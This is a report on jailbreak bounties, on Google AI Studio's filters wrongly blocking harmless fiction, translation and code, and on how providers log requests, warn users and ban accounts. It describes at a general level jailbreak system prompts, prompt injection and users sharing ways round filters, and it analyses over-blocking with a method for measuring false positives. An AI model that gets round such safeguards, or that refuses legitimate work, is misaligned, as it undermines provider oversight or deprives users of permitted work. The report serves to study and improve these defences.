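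According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, testers in these bounties received access to the protected model and the eight target questions, and reported how long each jailbreak took to develop. Rewards increased with the number of questions a jailbreak got the model to answer, up to a maximum of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign. For the later designs, Anthropic raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks, lowered them for narrower ones and paid extra for especially detailed answers. It also gave testers sample questions with the scoring criteria, which improved their submissions.

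Some participants may have joined mainly for free use of the model, so Anthropic's count of attempts included only people whose requests the classifiers had refused more than 5% of the time.

The attacks can then help improve the classifiers. Anthropic tested one set of classifiers only on conversations from testers whose work it had never used for training, which suggests that it trained classifiers on other testers' conversations. Training on a whole family of attacks should protect against more variants than blocking a single prompt.

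Bounties reach only some jailbreak writers. The $35,000 maximum was for jailbreaks that worked on questions about weapons capable of mass casualties, so someone with a prompt for explicit fiction would have had nothing to submit. A provider that relied on bounties alone would miss many of the prompts people share most.

In 2026, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. To help companies and governments judge how serious such reports are, Anthropic has also drafted a severity scale from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). It combines four scores:

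- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different attack tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find it

A prompt that is already public gets the full score for the last of these. But a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools gets a 0 with no further scoring, however widely people have shared it. The rating also depends on when someone rates the jailbreak. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak leads a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. This would have been severe in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then. Today it would rate 0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

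## Checking whether tighter filters block legitimate work

A filter tightened to stop jailbreaks can also block novels, translations and code. In March 2026, Google AI Studio users began complaining that this had happened to them. Their posts describe in detail what they saw on screen, but are weak evidence of how often the filter was wrong.

### The first reports

The main thread on Google's developer forum, *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, opens with a post by a fiction writer who had used the console for more than a year. The writer said that when a filter triggered, the reply used to stop but the text so far remained. AI Studio had since begun to show part of a reply, then delete all of it and display "Content blocked". The writer noticed this with Gemini 3.1 Pro and later found it on every model.

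A later post in the main thread dates the change to around 11 March, which fits a complaint from about 23 March that the thread had been open for almost 12 days. A separate thread, *Content blocked bug*, describes the same change from partial stops to full deletion. The related threads listed under a post by Balinor, one of the most persistent complainants, include three more about filters, all last active between 16 and 22 March. Given this many similar reports in so short a time, something in AI Studio probably did change.

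Logan Kilpatrick, whom users address as the head of AI Studio, replied for Google. In his first reply, he wrote that he had not seen the change and that "in general it seems to be working as intended", and he asked for a screen recording. He also wrote that AI Studio is for developers to test models quickly before building with the API, and is not a creative writing platform.

Users objected that they would have to record every session to catch an unpredictable deletion. One user had recorded a scene in which a drunken superhero frees a young man from an electronic collar. The text vanished partway through the rescue. The user admitted to "walking a fine line" with the story. The recording supports the claim that AI Studio displays text and then removes it, but it doesn't show which control removed the text or why.

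### Deletions, settings and frequency

The threads mix complaints about how AI Studio handles a block, whether its safety settings do anything, and how often the filter is wrong.

One argument for deleting the whole reply is that half of a forbidden answer may be harmful too. Users object that they have already seen the text by then, so deleting it protects nobody. Deletion also removes the evidence they would need to contest the block, and it could make an unchanged filter seem stricter. A writer who used to lose only the end of a scene could continue from the last good line, but now has to generate the whole scene again, and each attempt could trigger the filter.

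In *Why expose safety controls in AI Studio if they don't actually work?*, users report blocks with every adjustable category set to "off". Google's built-in protections stay on whatever the developer chooses, so these blocks aren't evidence of a fault. Kilpatrick said the visible settings are "a very old set of safety filters", kept as a fallback for early models such as Gemini 1 and no longer applicable in most cases. That is hard to reconcile with Google's documentation, which in October 2026 still presented the settings as current and had added a category for jailbreaks.

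The complaints about wrongful blocks go well beyond fiction. These examples all come from the main thread:

| What the user says the filter blocked | The user's explanation, if any |
|---|---|
| Laundry hanging on a line, in Russian | The word for laundry can also mean underwear |
| A character putting her hair up with a hair tie, in Russian | The word for a hair tie is also slang for a condom |
| A warning that a JPG preview doesn't show the quality after compression, in Russian | Perhaps the word "compression", or the capital letters |
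| A child eating ice cream in a café with his mother | None |
| A request for help installing a proxy from a guide | None |
| A question containing the digit 2 | The digit, because the question passed with "second" instead |

Other people were analysing articles and subtitles or correcting the spelling in their own text. In *Sensitivity of AI Studio filters to repeated prompts and regenerations*, a C++ programmer says a single harmless sentence got a long prompt blocked.

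### Why the complaints do not give an error rate

People post when the filter stops them, and nobody in the dispute could count the harmless requests that went through. One user in the main thread estimated that at least 70% of blocks were false positives. Even if that impression is accurate, the false positive rate, meaning the share of harmless requests that are blocked, could still be very low.

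The size of the thread is no better a measure, because many of the replies are "daily reminders" asking Kilpatrick to respond. The thread had 322 replies and 22,303 views by 20 November 2026, according to a later list under a post by Balinor. Some of the blocks may also have been correct. One person who complained of inconsistent filtering described writing sexually explicit role-play with "taboo roles".

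Heavy users will also have more replies blocked, even if the filter has the same error rate for everyone. If it wrongly blocks 1% of replies, independently of one another, a writer who generates 50 replies in an evening has about a 40% chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). At 0.1%, the chance is about 5%. Someone who sends two or three prompts a day might never notice the problem.

The most promising lead in the threads is that the filter may treat languages differently. An Iranian user reported that it repeatedly blocked a request in Persian but allowed the same request in English every time. Another user found that an English version passed after the filter had blocked the Russian one. The ambiguous Russian words also suggest a language effect. However, the pattern could partly reflect who posts, since Russian speakers may have gathered in this thread. A tester could check by sending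 the same few hundred harmless texts in English, Russian and Persian. Each version should be sent several times, because users say that a blocked request often succeeds on the second or third attempt.

### A fault or a deliberate change

Some users thought Google had tightened the filter on purpose. One argued that a company of its size finds it easier to block too much than to risk letting something through. Another suggested that Google was cutting replies short to save computing power. That seems unlikely because, as a third user pointed out, people who lose a reply usually generate it again.

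Those who suspected a fault noted that AI Studio had other serious bugs in the same weeks and that Google had announced no change. But providers don't always announce changes to their safeguards, so Google's silence is consistent with either a fault or a deliberate change. Kilpatrick's "working as intended" suggests a deliberate change, though he had just written that he hadn't seen one. Google may also have intended the deletions but not the blocking of sentences about laundry.

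Google's own records would settle the matter by showing what its engineers altered around 11 March. Outsiders would need results for a fixed set of texts from before and after that date:

- If Google changed only how AI Studio displays a block, the share of texts blocked would stay the same.
- If it lowered a threshold, the newly blocked texts would mostly be borderline ones that had scored just under the old limit.
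- If it introduced a new classifier, blocks could appear on unrelated texts, such as the JPG warning, and cluster in languages that the classifier handles badly.

Google could have added a new classifier deliberately without intending it to misread Russian, so even this test would not fully reveal Google's intentions. A quick reversal would have suggested a mistake, but users were still complaining in late July.

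Asking the model can't show whether a filter is blocking legitimate work, because the filter sends the model no feedback. When one user asked, the model answered "I swear, there are no blocks or filters on my end", and the user took this as a sign of a technical problem.

### The "not for consumer use" clause

New terms of service took effect on 23 March 2026, nearly two weeks after the thread began. In them, Google reserves AI Studio and the Gemini API for developers who are building something for work, "not for consumer use". Several users took this for a new rule and accused Google of changing the agreement instead of answering them. The restriction also seemed to echo Kilpatrick's remark about creative writing.

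Google added the clause between 20 November and 18 December 2025, almost three months before the reported change to the filter. The user who raised the alarm had compared the March terms with an archived version of 20 November, which did not contain the clause. Someone else then quoted the same sentence from the 18 December version in Google's archive, and the first user accepted the correction. A copy of the terms that Google issued in May 2025 also lacks the sentence at the start of its use restrictions, where it now appears.

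The clause weakens some of the complaints. Someone who uses AI Studio for private role-play is probably outside the permitted uses, while a company building a writing application is within them. A ghostwriter who works directly in the console is a less clear case, because the work is professional but may not count as "building" anything. A block on a harmless sentence about JPG files is still a false positive, even if the user's purpose isn't permitted.

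The terms also forbid attempts to bypass the protective measures, with no exception for measures that block harmless text by mistake. Some users shared ways to get around the filter with each other, and they may have broken the terms even if their texts were harmless.

### The dispute from April to November

About a month after asking for examples, Kilpatrick wrote in the main thread that he had asked his team to look at some error messages, which "should be cleaned up now". Users answered that the thread was about the filter. In the discussion of repeated prompts, a respondent who appears to work on Gemini wrote that attempts to reproduce the reported pattern had failed, and asked for the exact prompts. If the testers worked in English and the fault was mainly in other languages, both they and the users could have been right.

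In July, a developer complained in *AI Studio + Vertex AI* that new "hardwired" safety settings had made AI Studio and Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for building AI applications, almost useless. The post's only example is a passage by Gemini 3.1 Pro about being unable to step outside its instructions. A filter would have removed the reply, so the model wrote this passage itself. The developer also seems to have been urging the model to override those instructions, so the post is poor evidence that a filter was blocking legitimate work.

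By late July, one user found the filter milder than it had been two months earlier and wondered whether Google had responded to the criticism. Others still called it unstable and unpredictable.

Many users had pointed out that the Gemini chatbot accepted texts that AI Studio blocked, and concluded, as one did in *Really who created these safety filters*, that AI Studio's filter was at fault. Users later made similar complaints about the chatbot. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) reports that users blamed an update of about 26 August for blocks on harmless fiction and a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. In reviews after the update, the app's average Play Store rating fell from 4.66 stars to 3.86. The blog also cites a red-team report that the filters missed explicit images while blocking harmless creative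 work, but that report appeared on 9 August, so it can't describe the later update's effects.

The main thread was still active on 20 November. Another thread, about wrongful blocks and the quota they use up, had its latest post on 13 November.

### Testing a stricter filter before release

A provider could answer most of these questions before it releases a filter. It needs a sample of legitimate requests that resembles real use, including fiction, code, translation and long documents in every language it supports. Its own terms may limit which real prompts it can include. Google, for example, says human reviewers may read prompts from unpaid services to help improve its products, but it doesn't use prompts for that purpose if they come from paid services or from free use in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. A provider with similar terms may have to add prompts from volunteers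 or have some specially written.

Next, the provider sets a target false positive rate. Anthropic's figures for its classifiers give some idea of what is achievable. The classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in 2025, and the later version refused 0.05% of live queries. Both figures include justified refusals.

The target false positive rate determines how many harmless requests a provider needs to test. If a filter wrongly blocks a fraction *f* of harmless requests, the chance that it blocks none of *n* such requests is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*f*. So a provider that wants to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1% needs to test about 3,000 harmless requests if none are blocked, and more if any are.

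It also needs enough requests in each language, because an average can hide a serious problem:

| Harmless requests | Number tested | Wrongly blocked | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| All other languages | 9,800 | 5 | 0.05% |
| Total | 10,000 | 15 | 0.15% |

In this invented example, the total looks tolerable, but the filter blocks one harmless Russian request in 20.

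The provider can then run the new filter alongside the old one, recording what it would have blocked without acting on it. Reviewers who know the languages concerned read the cases where the two filters differ and decide which blocks were wrong. The provider should also count how many more jailbreaks the new filter catches, since a filter can block more text and still miss much of what it is meant to stop. After release, users can report incorrect blocks, as AI Studio already allows through its thumbs-down button, but these reports have the same bias as forum posts.

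A notice to users should give the date of the change, the models and products affected, what happens to a partly written reply, and which safety settings still apply. It needn't reveal what triggers the filter. Fiction writers have asked OpenAI for something similar. In *New content filters are crippling creative writting and narrative role-playing*, Ledrake wanted a clear explanation whenever the service blocks a message. If Google had published even a short notice in March, users wouldn't have had to guess whether the deletions were a bug.

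The provider should also decide whether wrongly blocked replies count against a user's quota. AI Studio users report that blocked replies count against their quotas, including paid ones. One user proposed an automatic refund, which would require only the code that marks a block, not access to the text. Unlimited refunds would let people probe the filter without using up their quota, but a daily cap would limit this while still covering an ordinary user's occasional wrongful block.

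## Monitoring use, warning users and banning accounts

Even if a developer sets every adjustable filter in Google AI Studio to "off", Google still scans and logs the requests. It can also warn the developer or close the account.

### Why "off" does not stop monitoring

Providers log and review use to find breaches of their rules. This abuse monitoring leads to decisions about customers, whereas a safety filter blocks or allows a single piece of text. Google's *Additional usage policies*, which apply to both AI Studio and the Gemini API, describe automated scans for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content, among other things. Google's filters for those four subjects compare text with a threshold that the developer sets, and the developer can turn them off. The scans look for breaches of Google's Prohibited Use Policy, which applies whatever settings the developer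 chooses.

Google's safety filters and abuse monitoring overlap a little. Google's staff may review text that either the safety filters or the abuse detection systems flag, and Google lists safety filter triggers among the usage details it collects from paying customers. Turning a filter off may therefore remove one source of flags, but the abuse detection systems keep running.

Google's logs also include jailbreak system prompts, because its terms treat system instructions and any files sent with the prompt as part of it. A reviewer could therefore see both a system prompt that claims an exemption from all rules and the user's message that followed it.

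### Google's process for the Gemini API

Google keeps prompts, any context sent with them and the model's output for 55 days. If a project consistently shows suspicious activity, Google may flag it for manual review. An authorised employee can then read the flagged content and confirm or correct the automated classification. Google says it uses these logs only to enforce its policies, not to train models.

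If the use breaks its policies, Google may email the developer to ask about it and discuss how to make it comply. It may also temporarily limit access to the API or suspend it. As a last resort, for serious violations, it may permanently close access to the Gemini API "and other Google services", so someone who tests jailbreaks from their main account could lose those services too. Google doesn't commit to taking these steps in order, and it doesn't say how many breaches lead to each one.

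The company behind the novelist's writing application might be flagged because its customers write violent scenes with the filter off. A reviewer reading the logs would see that the scenes are fiction and could correct the classification, or email the company to ask what its product does. A developer using a general exemption prompt with a slot for any request would find that email harder to answer. Google's terms forbid attempts to bypass its protective measures, so that developer could be in breach even if the model refused every request.

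The same rule could affect people who test sellers' claims. A reviewer would find little to object to in a few runs of a harmless request, but a prompt line that claims to switch off the filters can still look like an attempt to bypass them. Testers should keep a record of what they sent and why.

Google's console can keep that record for developers. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes logs that belong to the developer and are separate from any logs held for abuse monitoring. They are available for projects with billing enabled, and are on by default for Google's newer interface and, in projects created since 26 October 2026, for the older one. Turning them off doesn't affect the 55-day abuse-monitoring log, but it leaves the developer with less evidence in a dispute.

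How long a provider keeps its logs also limits what it can find afterwards. If Google first noticed a prompt on a prompt-collection website after the 23-day average lag of 2023, a 55-day log would typically still hold requests from the day someone first posted the prompt. With the 109-day lag of the "Anarchy" prompts, Google would already have deleted the earliest requests.

### Logging of paid use since December 2024

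Google emailed customers to say that it would log paid use of the Gemini API from 13 December 2024, keep prompts and responses for 55 days, and not train models on them. The software developer Simon Willison quoted the email in his blog post *Preview*. He wasn't sure that anything had changed except the retention period, which he thought had been 30 days, though he had trouble finding that figure in writing. He also noticed that Google could use the logs for legally required disclosures, which sounded to him as if somebody could subpoena them.

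Under the terms Google introduced on that date, the logs were only for detecting breaches of the use policy and making required disclosures. By March 2026, Google had widened the first purpose to "detecting and preventing" breaches. It had also relaxed its position on filters. The 2024 terms told developers to lower their safety settings only if this was necessary and appropriate for their use, whereas the current terms make developers responsible for choosing suitable settings. The adjustable filters are now off by default on recent models, so Google probably relies less on them than before and more on the model's training and later review.

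### How logging differs on Google Cloud

On Google Cloud, the amount of logging depends on the model. For most of Google's own models, Google may log a customer's prompts if its classifiers detect suspicious activity that needs investigation, and it can keep those prompts for up to 90 days. For other companies' models that Google designates as "Advanced AI", it logs every prompt and response and keeps them for up to 30 days.

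| Service | What Google logs | How long it keeps the logs | Main exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini API and AI Studio | Prompts, context and outputs | 55 days | Projects approved for zero data retention |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Prompts, after classifiers detect suspicious activity | Up to 90 days | Customers with a Master Agreement |
| Google Cloud, "Google Frontier Models" | Prompts and responses, at Google's discretion | Up to 30 days | Master Agreement customers, from human review only |
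| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Projects that the model's provider approves |

The 90-day retention period is longer than the 30-day one, but it covers only prompts from customers whose activity a classifier has already found suspicious. If the classifier misses a jailbreak on an ordinary model, there may be no log to review later. On an Advanced AI model, a reviewer or a better detector would still have up to 30 days to find the jailbreak.

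The Advanced AI list includes all versions of Claude Mythos and Claude Fable and four families of OpenAI models (Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna). Before a project can use them, someone with authority to bind the organisation must accept an addendum on monitoring. To use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the customer must also let Google share the logged data with Anthropic, so using these models through Google doesn't avoid Anthropic's monitoring.

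"Google Frontier Models" currently includes only one model, a version of Gemini 4 Argon labelled "Cyber Permissive". Google stores the model's logs inside the customer's own environment and may process them into "anonymized shingles" to analyse patterns of use. Shingles are short, overlapping runs of words or characters, and comparing them is a standard way to find near-copies of a text. Google doesn't mention shared jailbreaks here, but the technique could help it recognise one without anybody reading the prompt.

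### Exemptions and zero data retention

Many large customers are exempt from some of this logging. A company with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a contract separate from the standard online terms, is exempt by default from prompt logging on most Google models. Google lists no default exemption for Master Agreement customers who use Advanced AI models. Customers on the online terms can request an exception, according to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI and zero data retention*.

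Google can approve individual Gemini API projects for zero data retention. For these projects, it removes prompts, responses and identifying details such as IP addresses before logging, and marks the record as sanitised.

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs on all API use for up to 30 days. It keeps them longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the scores OpenAI's classifiers gave them. Approved customers can have their content left out of the logs.

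A provider that keeps no customer content has a harder time detecting some misuse. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its existing safety systems for zero-retention customers judge each interaction individually, while some serious risks may become visible only across several. For example, a user might try 40 rewordings of one exploit in a week without any single request looking suspicious. To address this, OpenAI built Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and was still in testing with early customers in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system would send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. Anthropic instead introduced 30-day retention for business customers who use Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

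### OpenAI's warnings and the seven-day period

OpenAI introduced a formal warning process with GPT-5. OpenAI sorts requests by risk, and an organisation that repeatedly reaches the high-risk thresholds gets an error and a warning by email. If the organisation keeps sending high-risk requests past the warning's deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI ends its access to the model.

This process is narrower than its general description suggests. OpenAI says it may currently block users for suspicious biological or chemical activity, and that the criteria may change. A jailbreak system prompt for explicit fiction would presumably not trigger a block, but it could still bring a warning under OpenAI's general account rules, because OpenAI lists attempts to bypass safety filters among the reasons for one. Continued violations can lead to permanent closure, but discussing a sensitive topic does not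 by itself mean that OpenAI will permanently close an account.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a separate process for models that OpenAI rates as High or Critical for cybersecurity risk. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access, and requests then return the error code `cyber_policy`. OpenAI tells customers to contact support if they need access back before "the 7-day period ends". The seven days therefore seem to be the length of the restriction, whereas in the GPT-5 process they are the time a customer has to stop the requests. Anyone who receives a notice should check whether it gives a deadline or announces a suspension.

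OpenAI applies much the same cybersecurity process to customers with zero data retention, with an additional check on each request that can interrupt a reply. It can also limit their access if suspicious activity reaches a threshold, so it evidently keeps some tally of that activity without keeping the prompts. OpenAI acknowledges that these checks may occasionally flag legitimate security research, and it runs an approved access programme for such work.

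### Blocking one user and sparing the developer

All of a developer's customers reach OpenAI through the same account. A safety identifier, a code that the developer sends with each request, lets OpenAI tell these end users apart without knowing their names. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* tells developers to create the identifier by hashing the username or email address. Hashing always turns the same input into the same string of characters, but the string doesn't reveal the input.

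Suppose the writing application has 2,000 customers, and one of them pastes in a shared exploit and repeatedly asks how to grow a dangerous pathogen. Without identifiers, OpenAI can trace the requests only to the company, and if the requests continue after the warning, all 2,000 customers lose access to the model. With identifiers, OpenAI can trace the requests to one identifier and block it. Later requests with that identifier return an "identifier blocked" error, and the other 1,999 customers keep their access.

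OpenAI may start with a milder measure, such as delaying a user's streamed replies while it runs additional checks. It then either releases the reply or stops the request before any text appears. The user would notice only a pause, so OpenAI suggests that developers show a loading symbol.

OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. If it blocks a user by mistake, that user would presumably need a new identifier from the developer, yet OpenAI also asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. OpenAI is more lenient in its cybersecurity process, where it restricts individual users only after human review and warnings, and only temporarily.

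Safety identifiers are optional, and they work only as well as the developer's sign-up process. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI accepts a session ID, but a visitor who starts a new session would probably get a new one. Even with identifiers, the whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations.

Customer identifiers help least when the jailbreak is in the developer's own system prompt. Every customer's request then includes it, so blocking one identifier would leave the prompt in use. A reviewer might still use the identifiers to judge whether the problem is more likely to be one customer (violations under one identifier out of 2,000) or the application (violations under hundreds).

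Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* recommends a similar system. Developers can send Anthropic hashed user IDs, which let it pinpoint violations more precisely. Anthropic also advises them to store an ID with each request, and to warn, slow down or suspend users who repeatedly break its rules.

### Anthropic's warnings to API customers

Anthropic warns users if it believes their prompts break its usage policy. For API customers, it links warnings to continuing levels of violation across the entire account. A warning may therefore not correspond to any one prompt, and a developer with several applications on one account may have to search all of them for the cause.

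Anthropic doesn't say whether it measures these levels as a number of violations or as a share of requests, which could matter a lot to a large service. If one request in 2,000 breaks the rules, a service that handles 10,000 requests a day sends five violations, and one that handles a million sends 500. A limit on the number of violations would affect the larger service first, even though its customers break the rules no more often.

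Anthropic gives three reasons for banning accounts: repeated violations of its usage policy, creating an account from an unsupported location, and breaches of its terms of service. To appeal, users have to log in with the banned account and fill in a form. They can delete the account and may be able to export their data, depending on the violation.

Anthropic can also put a whole organisation "on hold" for unusual activity while a member's own account remains in good standing. The member then sees a notice on logging in and can request a review.

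### What Anthropic's ban figures show

Anthropic publishes its ban totals every six months. In February 2025, it reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024. The total fell to 690,000 in the August 2025 report, then rose to 1.45 million in the January 2026 report. In July 2026, Anthropic reported 11.4 million bans for the first half of the year.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
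|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have become more willing to accept appeals. The totals don't show which explanation is correct.

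The 10.6% is the share of appeals that succeeded, and most banned users didn't appeal, so it doesn't measure how many bans were wrong. The 42,000 overturned bans equal about 0.4% of the bans in that period. If everyone had appealed and succeeded at the same rate, Anthropic would have overturned about 1.2 million. The number of mistaken bans is probably between 42,000 and 1.2 million, because people who open throwaway accounts to break the rules have little reason to appeal, but some people with a good case never try. Some of the appeals may also concern bans from an earlier period.

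Anthropic's ban totals cover breaches of the usage policy, the terms of service and the supported-region policy, with no breakdown by reason, so they don't show how many bans were for jailbreaking. Someone banned only for opening an account in an unsupported country counts the same as someone banned for developing an exploit. The totals also combine users of Anthropic's chatbot with API customers.

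Anthropic has also changed how it describes the figures. In both 2025 reports, it mentioned only violations of the usage policy, but in the two 2026 reports it added the terms of service and supported regions. It is unclear whether Anthropic started counting more kinds of ban or just described the same count more fully. Either way, the jump to 11.4 million is poor evidence that jailbreaking increased.

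No provider appears to publish the number of accounts it has banned for jailbreaking. OpenAI and Google describe their enforcement procedures without giving totals. Anthropic publishes enforcement reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, but they cover only certain features of Claude.ai, its chatbot site.

The closest available figure comes from Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States. Customers whose use broke Anthropic's rules accounted for an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The figure doesn't isolate jailbreaks, but it suggests that Anthropic has a financial reason not to ban paying customers lightly. The company also warned investors that tighter restrictions could slow its revenue growth.

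Ban counts would be more useful if they were broken down by reason and product, and if they separated failed jailbreak attempts from successful ones. Anthropic already breaks down its reports of child sexual abuse material by how it found the material, so a similar breakdown of bans seems feasible.

### Complaints about unexplained bans

On 17 April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 Claude accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026), Anthropic's email cited a breach of its usage policy but didn't identify the rule or the conduct, and the only way to appeal was an online form. Pato Molina, Belo's chief technology officer according to NDTV, said the company had received no warning. Anthropic restored access after 15 hours, and the only apparent explanation was a false positive. Tom's Hardware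 could not tell whether Anthropic restored access on its own initiative or because of the bad publicity.

Earlier that month, Anthropic had suspended Peter Steinberger, the creator of the AI agent OpenClaw, over "suspicious" activity. dev.ua's *Anthropic temporarily bans OpenClaw creator from accessing Claude*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says he announced that his account had been restored a few hours after his post about the suspension went viral. Neither his case nor Belo's is known to have involved a jailbreak.

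Customers with less publicity may wait longer. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an anonymous poster, alpinisme, wrote that about 70 people at an agricultural technology company had lost their Claude accounts on the same day, and that Anthropic hadn't replied a day and a half later. The company's API keys still worked, and Anthropic sent it a renewal bill, but its administrators couldn't view usage or billing because the ban covered their email addresses. This report is unconfirmed. If it is accurate, the ban left the API running but locked out the people who could have investigated how the company was using it.

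In *I was banned from Claude for scaffolding a CLAUDE.md file*, the developer hugodaniel describes learning of the ban from an error message that read "This organization has been disabled", despite having an individual subscription at €220 a month. A CLAUDE.md file holds standing instructions for Anthropic's coding tool, much as a system prompt does. An automated detector could conceivably mistake such instructions for an attack, but the developer inferred that the file led to the ban.

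Google has had similar complaints about its coding tool, Antigravity. In *Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, paying users object to being banned without warning for connecting other companies' tools. One asks Google to replace permanent bans with temporary limits when an agent's use spikes. The dispute is about which software may use a subscription, so these bans would also provide little evidence about jailbreaks.

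Anthropic faced more complaints in October 2026. The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) reported that users in Russia had been losing their accounts since 1 October and had received notices citing suspicious signals of a rule violation. One had paid $200 a month for more than a year. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) later described complaints from people who had verified their identity with Russian documents. One person who complained was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026), so location alone may not explain the bans. Anthropic says it uses the checks for security and compliance, but it hasn't publicly addressed these cases or confirmed that nationality was the reason.

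Providers have some reason to keep their notices vague, because a persistent prompt writer who knew which message triggered a ban would know what to change. But a company like Belo can't correct a problem, or find out which employee caused it, without knowing roughly what happened. A notice could include the policy area and the dates without quoting the message. Anthropic already names the policy area for some requests that its classifiers block, so including it in ban notices would probably give attackers little information they couldn't already get.

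The notice also has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI lets developers have warnings and deactivation notices about a safety identifier sent to their own support or investigation teams. The poster at the agricultural company received an email about their own account and at first thought the ban was personal.

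## Approving exceptions and suing sellers of bypass tools

Providers ban people for trying to defeat their safeguards, but they also approve some customers to use models with fewer restrictions. Microsoft has sued a group that it accuses of selling illegal access to its image generator, along with ways to bypass its safeguards.

### What the contracts forbid

Google's enforcement page, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, lists "attempts to circumvent safety protections" as misuse. Its only example is prompt injection, which means slipping new instructions to a model, often inside a document the model reads. When Google confirms a violation, it notifies the user, and anyone whose account it restricts can appeal through a link in the notice.

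As PiunikaWeb reported in advance, the 15 January 2026 terms of X, the social network that offers the Grok chatbot, forbid "jailbreaking", "prompt engineering" and "prompt injection" intended to override safety controls, and X may close the account of anyone who breaks them. Prompt engineering usually just means writing prompts carefully, so the clause would cover almost every developer if it weren't limited to attempts to override safety controls.

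A jailbreak system prompt probably breaks both X's and Google's rules. X gives users clearer notice, while Google's general wording would also cover techniques that nobody has named yet. PiunikaWeb said that X's new terms, Reddit's ban of r/ChatGPTJailbreak and GitHub's removal of repositories looked coordinated, but the only evidence it gives is their timing.

OpenAI already lists attempts to bypass safety filters among its reasons for warning an account. For security work, its rules depend heavily on permission. Its Cyber Abuse Policy for approved security customers forbids compromising an information system. It also forbids "dual-use" activities, which can serve attack or defence, if the person has malicious intent, lacks authorisation or exceeds it. Anthropic likewise prohibits some activities even for approved security customers, including extortion, mass destruction of data and any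 request with stated malicious intent.

The same request can be allowed from one person and forbidden from another. A thief and a tester hired by a bank might both ask for code that proves a flaw in the bank's website is real. Either can claim in the system prompt that the bank has given permission, so the provider needs evidence from outside the conversation to tell them apart.

### Research on the safeguards themselves

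Google's enforcement page makes no exception for research. The approved security programmes don't obviously cover jailbreak research either, because they are for testing other software. OpenAI says approval doesn't authorise activity on systems the customer neither owns nor has explicit permission to test. That seems to exclude attacks on OpenAI's own safeguards unless OpenAI has agreed to them separately. Anthropic's programme covers independent bug bounty work, but only within the bounty's rules.

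Researchers who want to study jailbreaks are safest working under a provider's bug bounty or another written agreement with it. An academic who copies prompts from a forum and tries them from an ordinary account can continue only as long as the provider tolerates it. Large studies like the one by Shen and colleagues involve so many forbidden requests that an automated monitor could easily flag the traffic as persistent abuse.

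A notice that OpenAI is delaying a reply to run an extra check does not by itself mean that the company has found a violation, according to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*.

### Four routes to fewer restrictions

A customer who needs fewer restrictions can ask for them. After checking the customer, the provider attaches the permission to an account, a project or a group of users. On OpenAI's API, for example, a developer whose organisation already has approval selects the access level in the `access_programs.cyber` field. Claiming that access in a system prompt would not set the field or change a filter threshold.

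| Route | Who qualifies | What changes | What monitoring remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's modified content filters | Managed customers only | Filters for four kinds of harm can be partly or fully off | Abuse monitoring, which is separate from the filters |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Organisations, and individuals for the lowest tier | Fewer blocks on security work | Stored data and human review of flags, with some exemptions |
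| OpenAI's Daybreak | Verified organisations, and individuals for the lower tier | Fewer refusals of security work on some models | Automated checks; ordinary logging unless OpenAI has approved an exemption |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Governments and other vetted defenders | No cybersecurity guardrails | Logs for up to 30 days; human review for some customers |

**Microsoft** lets only managed customers apply to turn the filters off, and in December 2025 it said that it was not possible to become one. An approved customer can also choose "annotate only", which keeps the severity ratings but blocks nothing. Microsoft's route is the only one of the four that covers violence and sexual content. A company with a crime-writing application could use it if Microsoft already managed its account. Otherwise, the company would have to use the loosest ordinary threshold.

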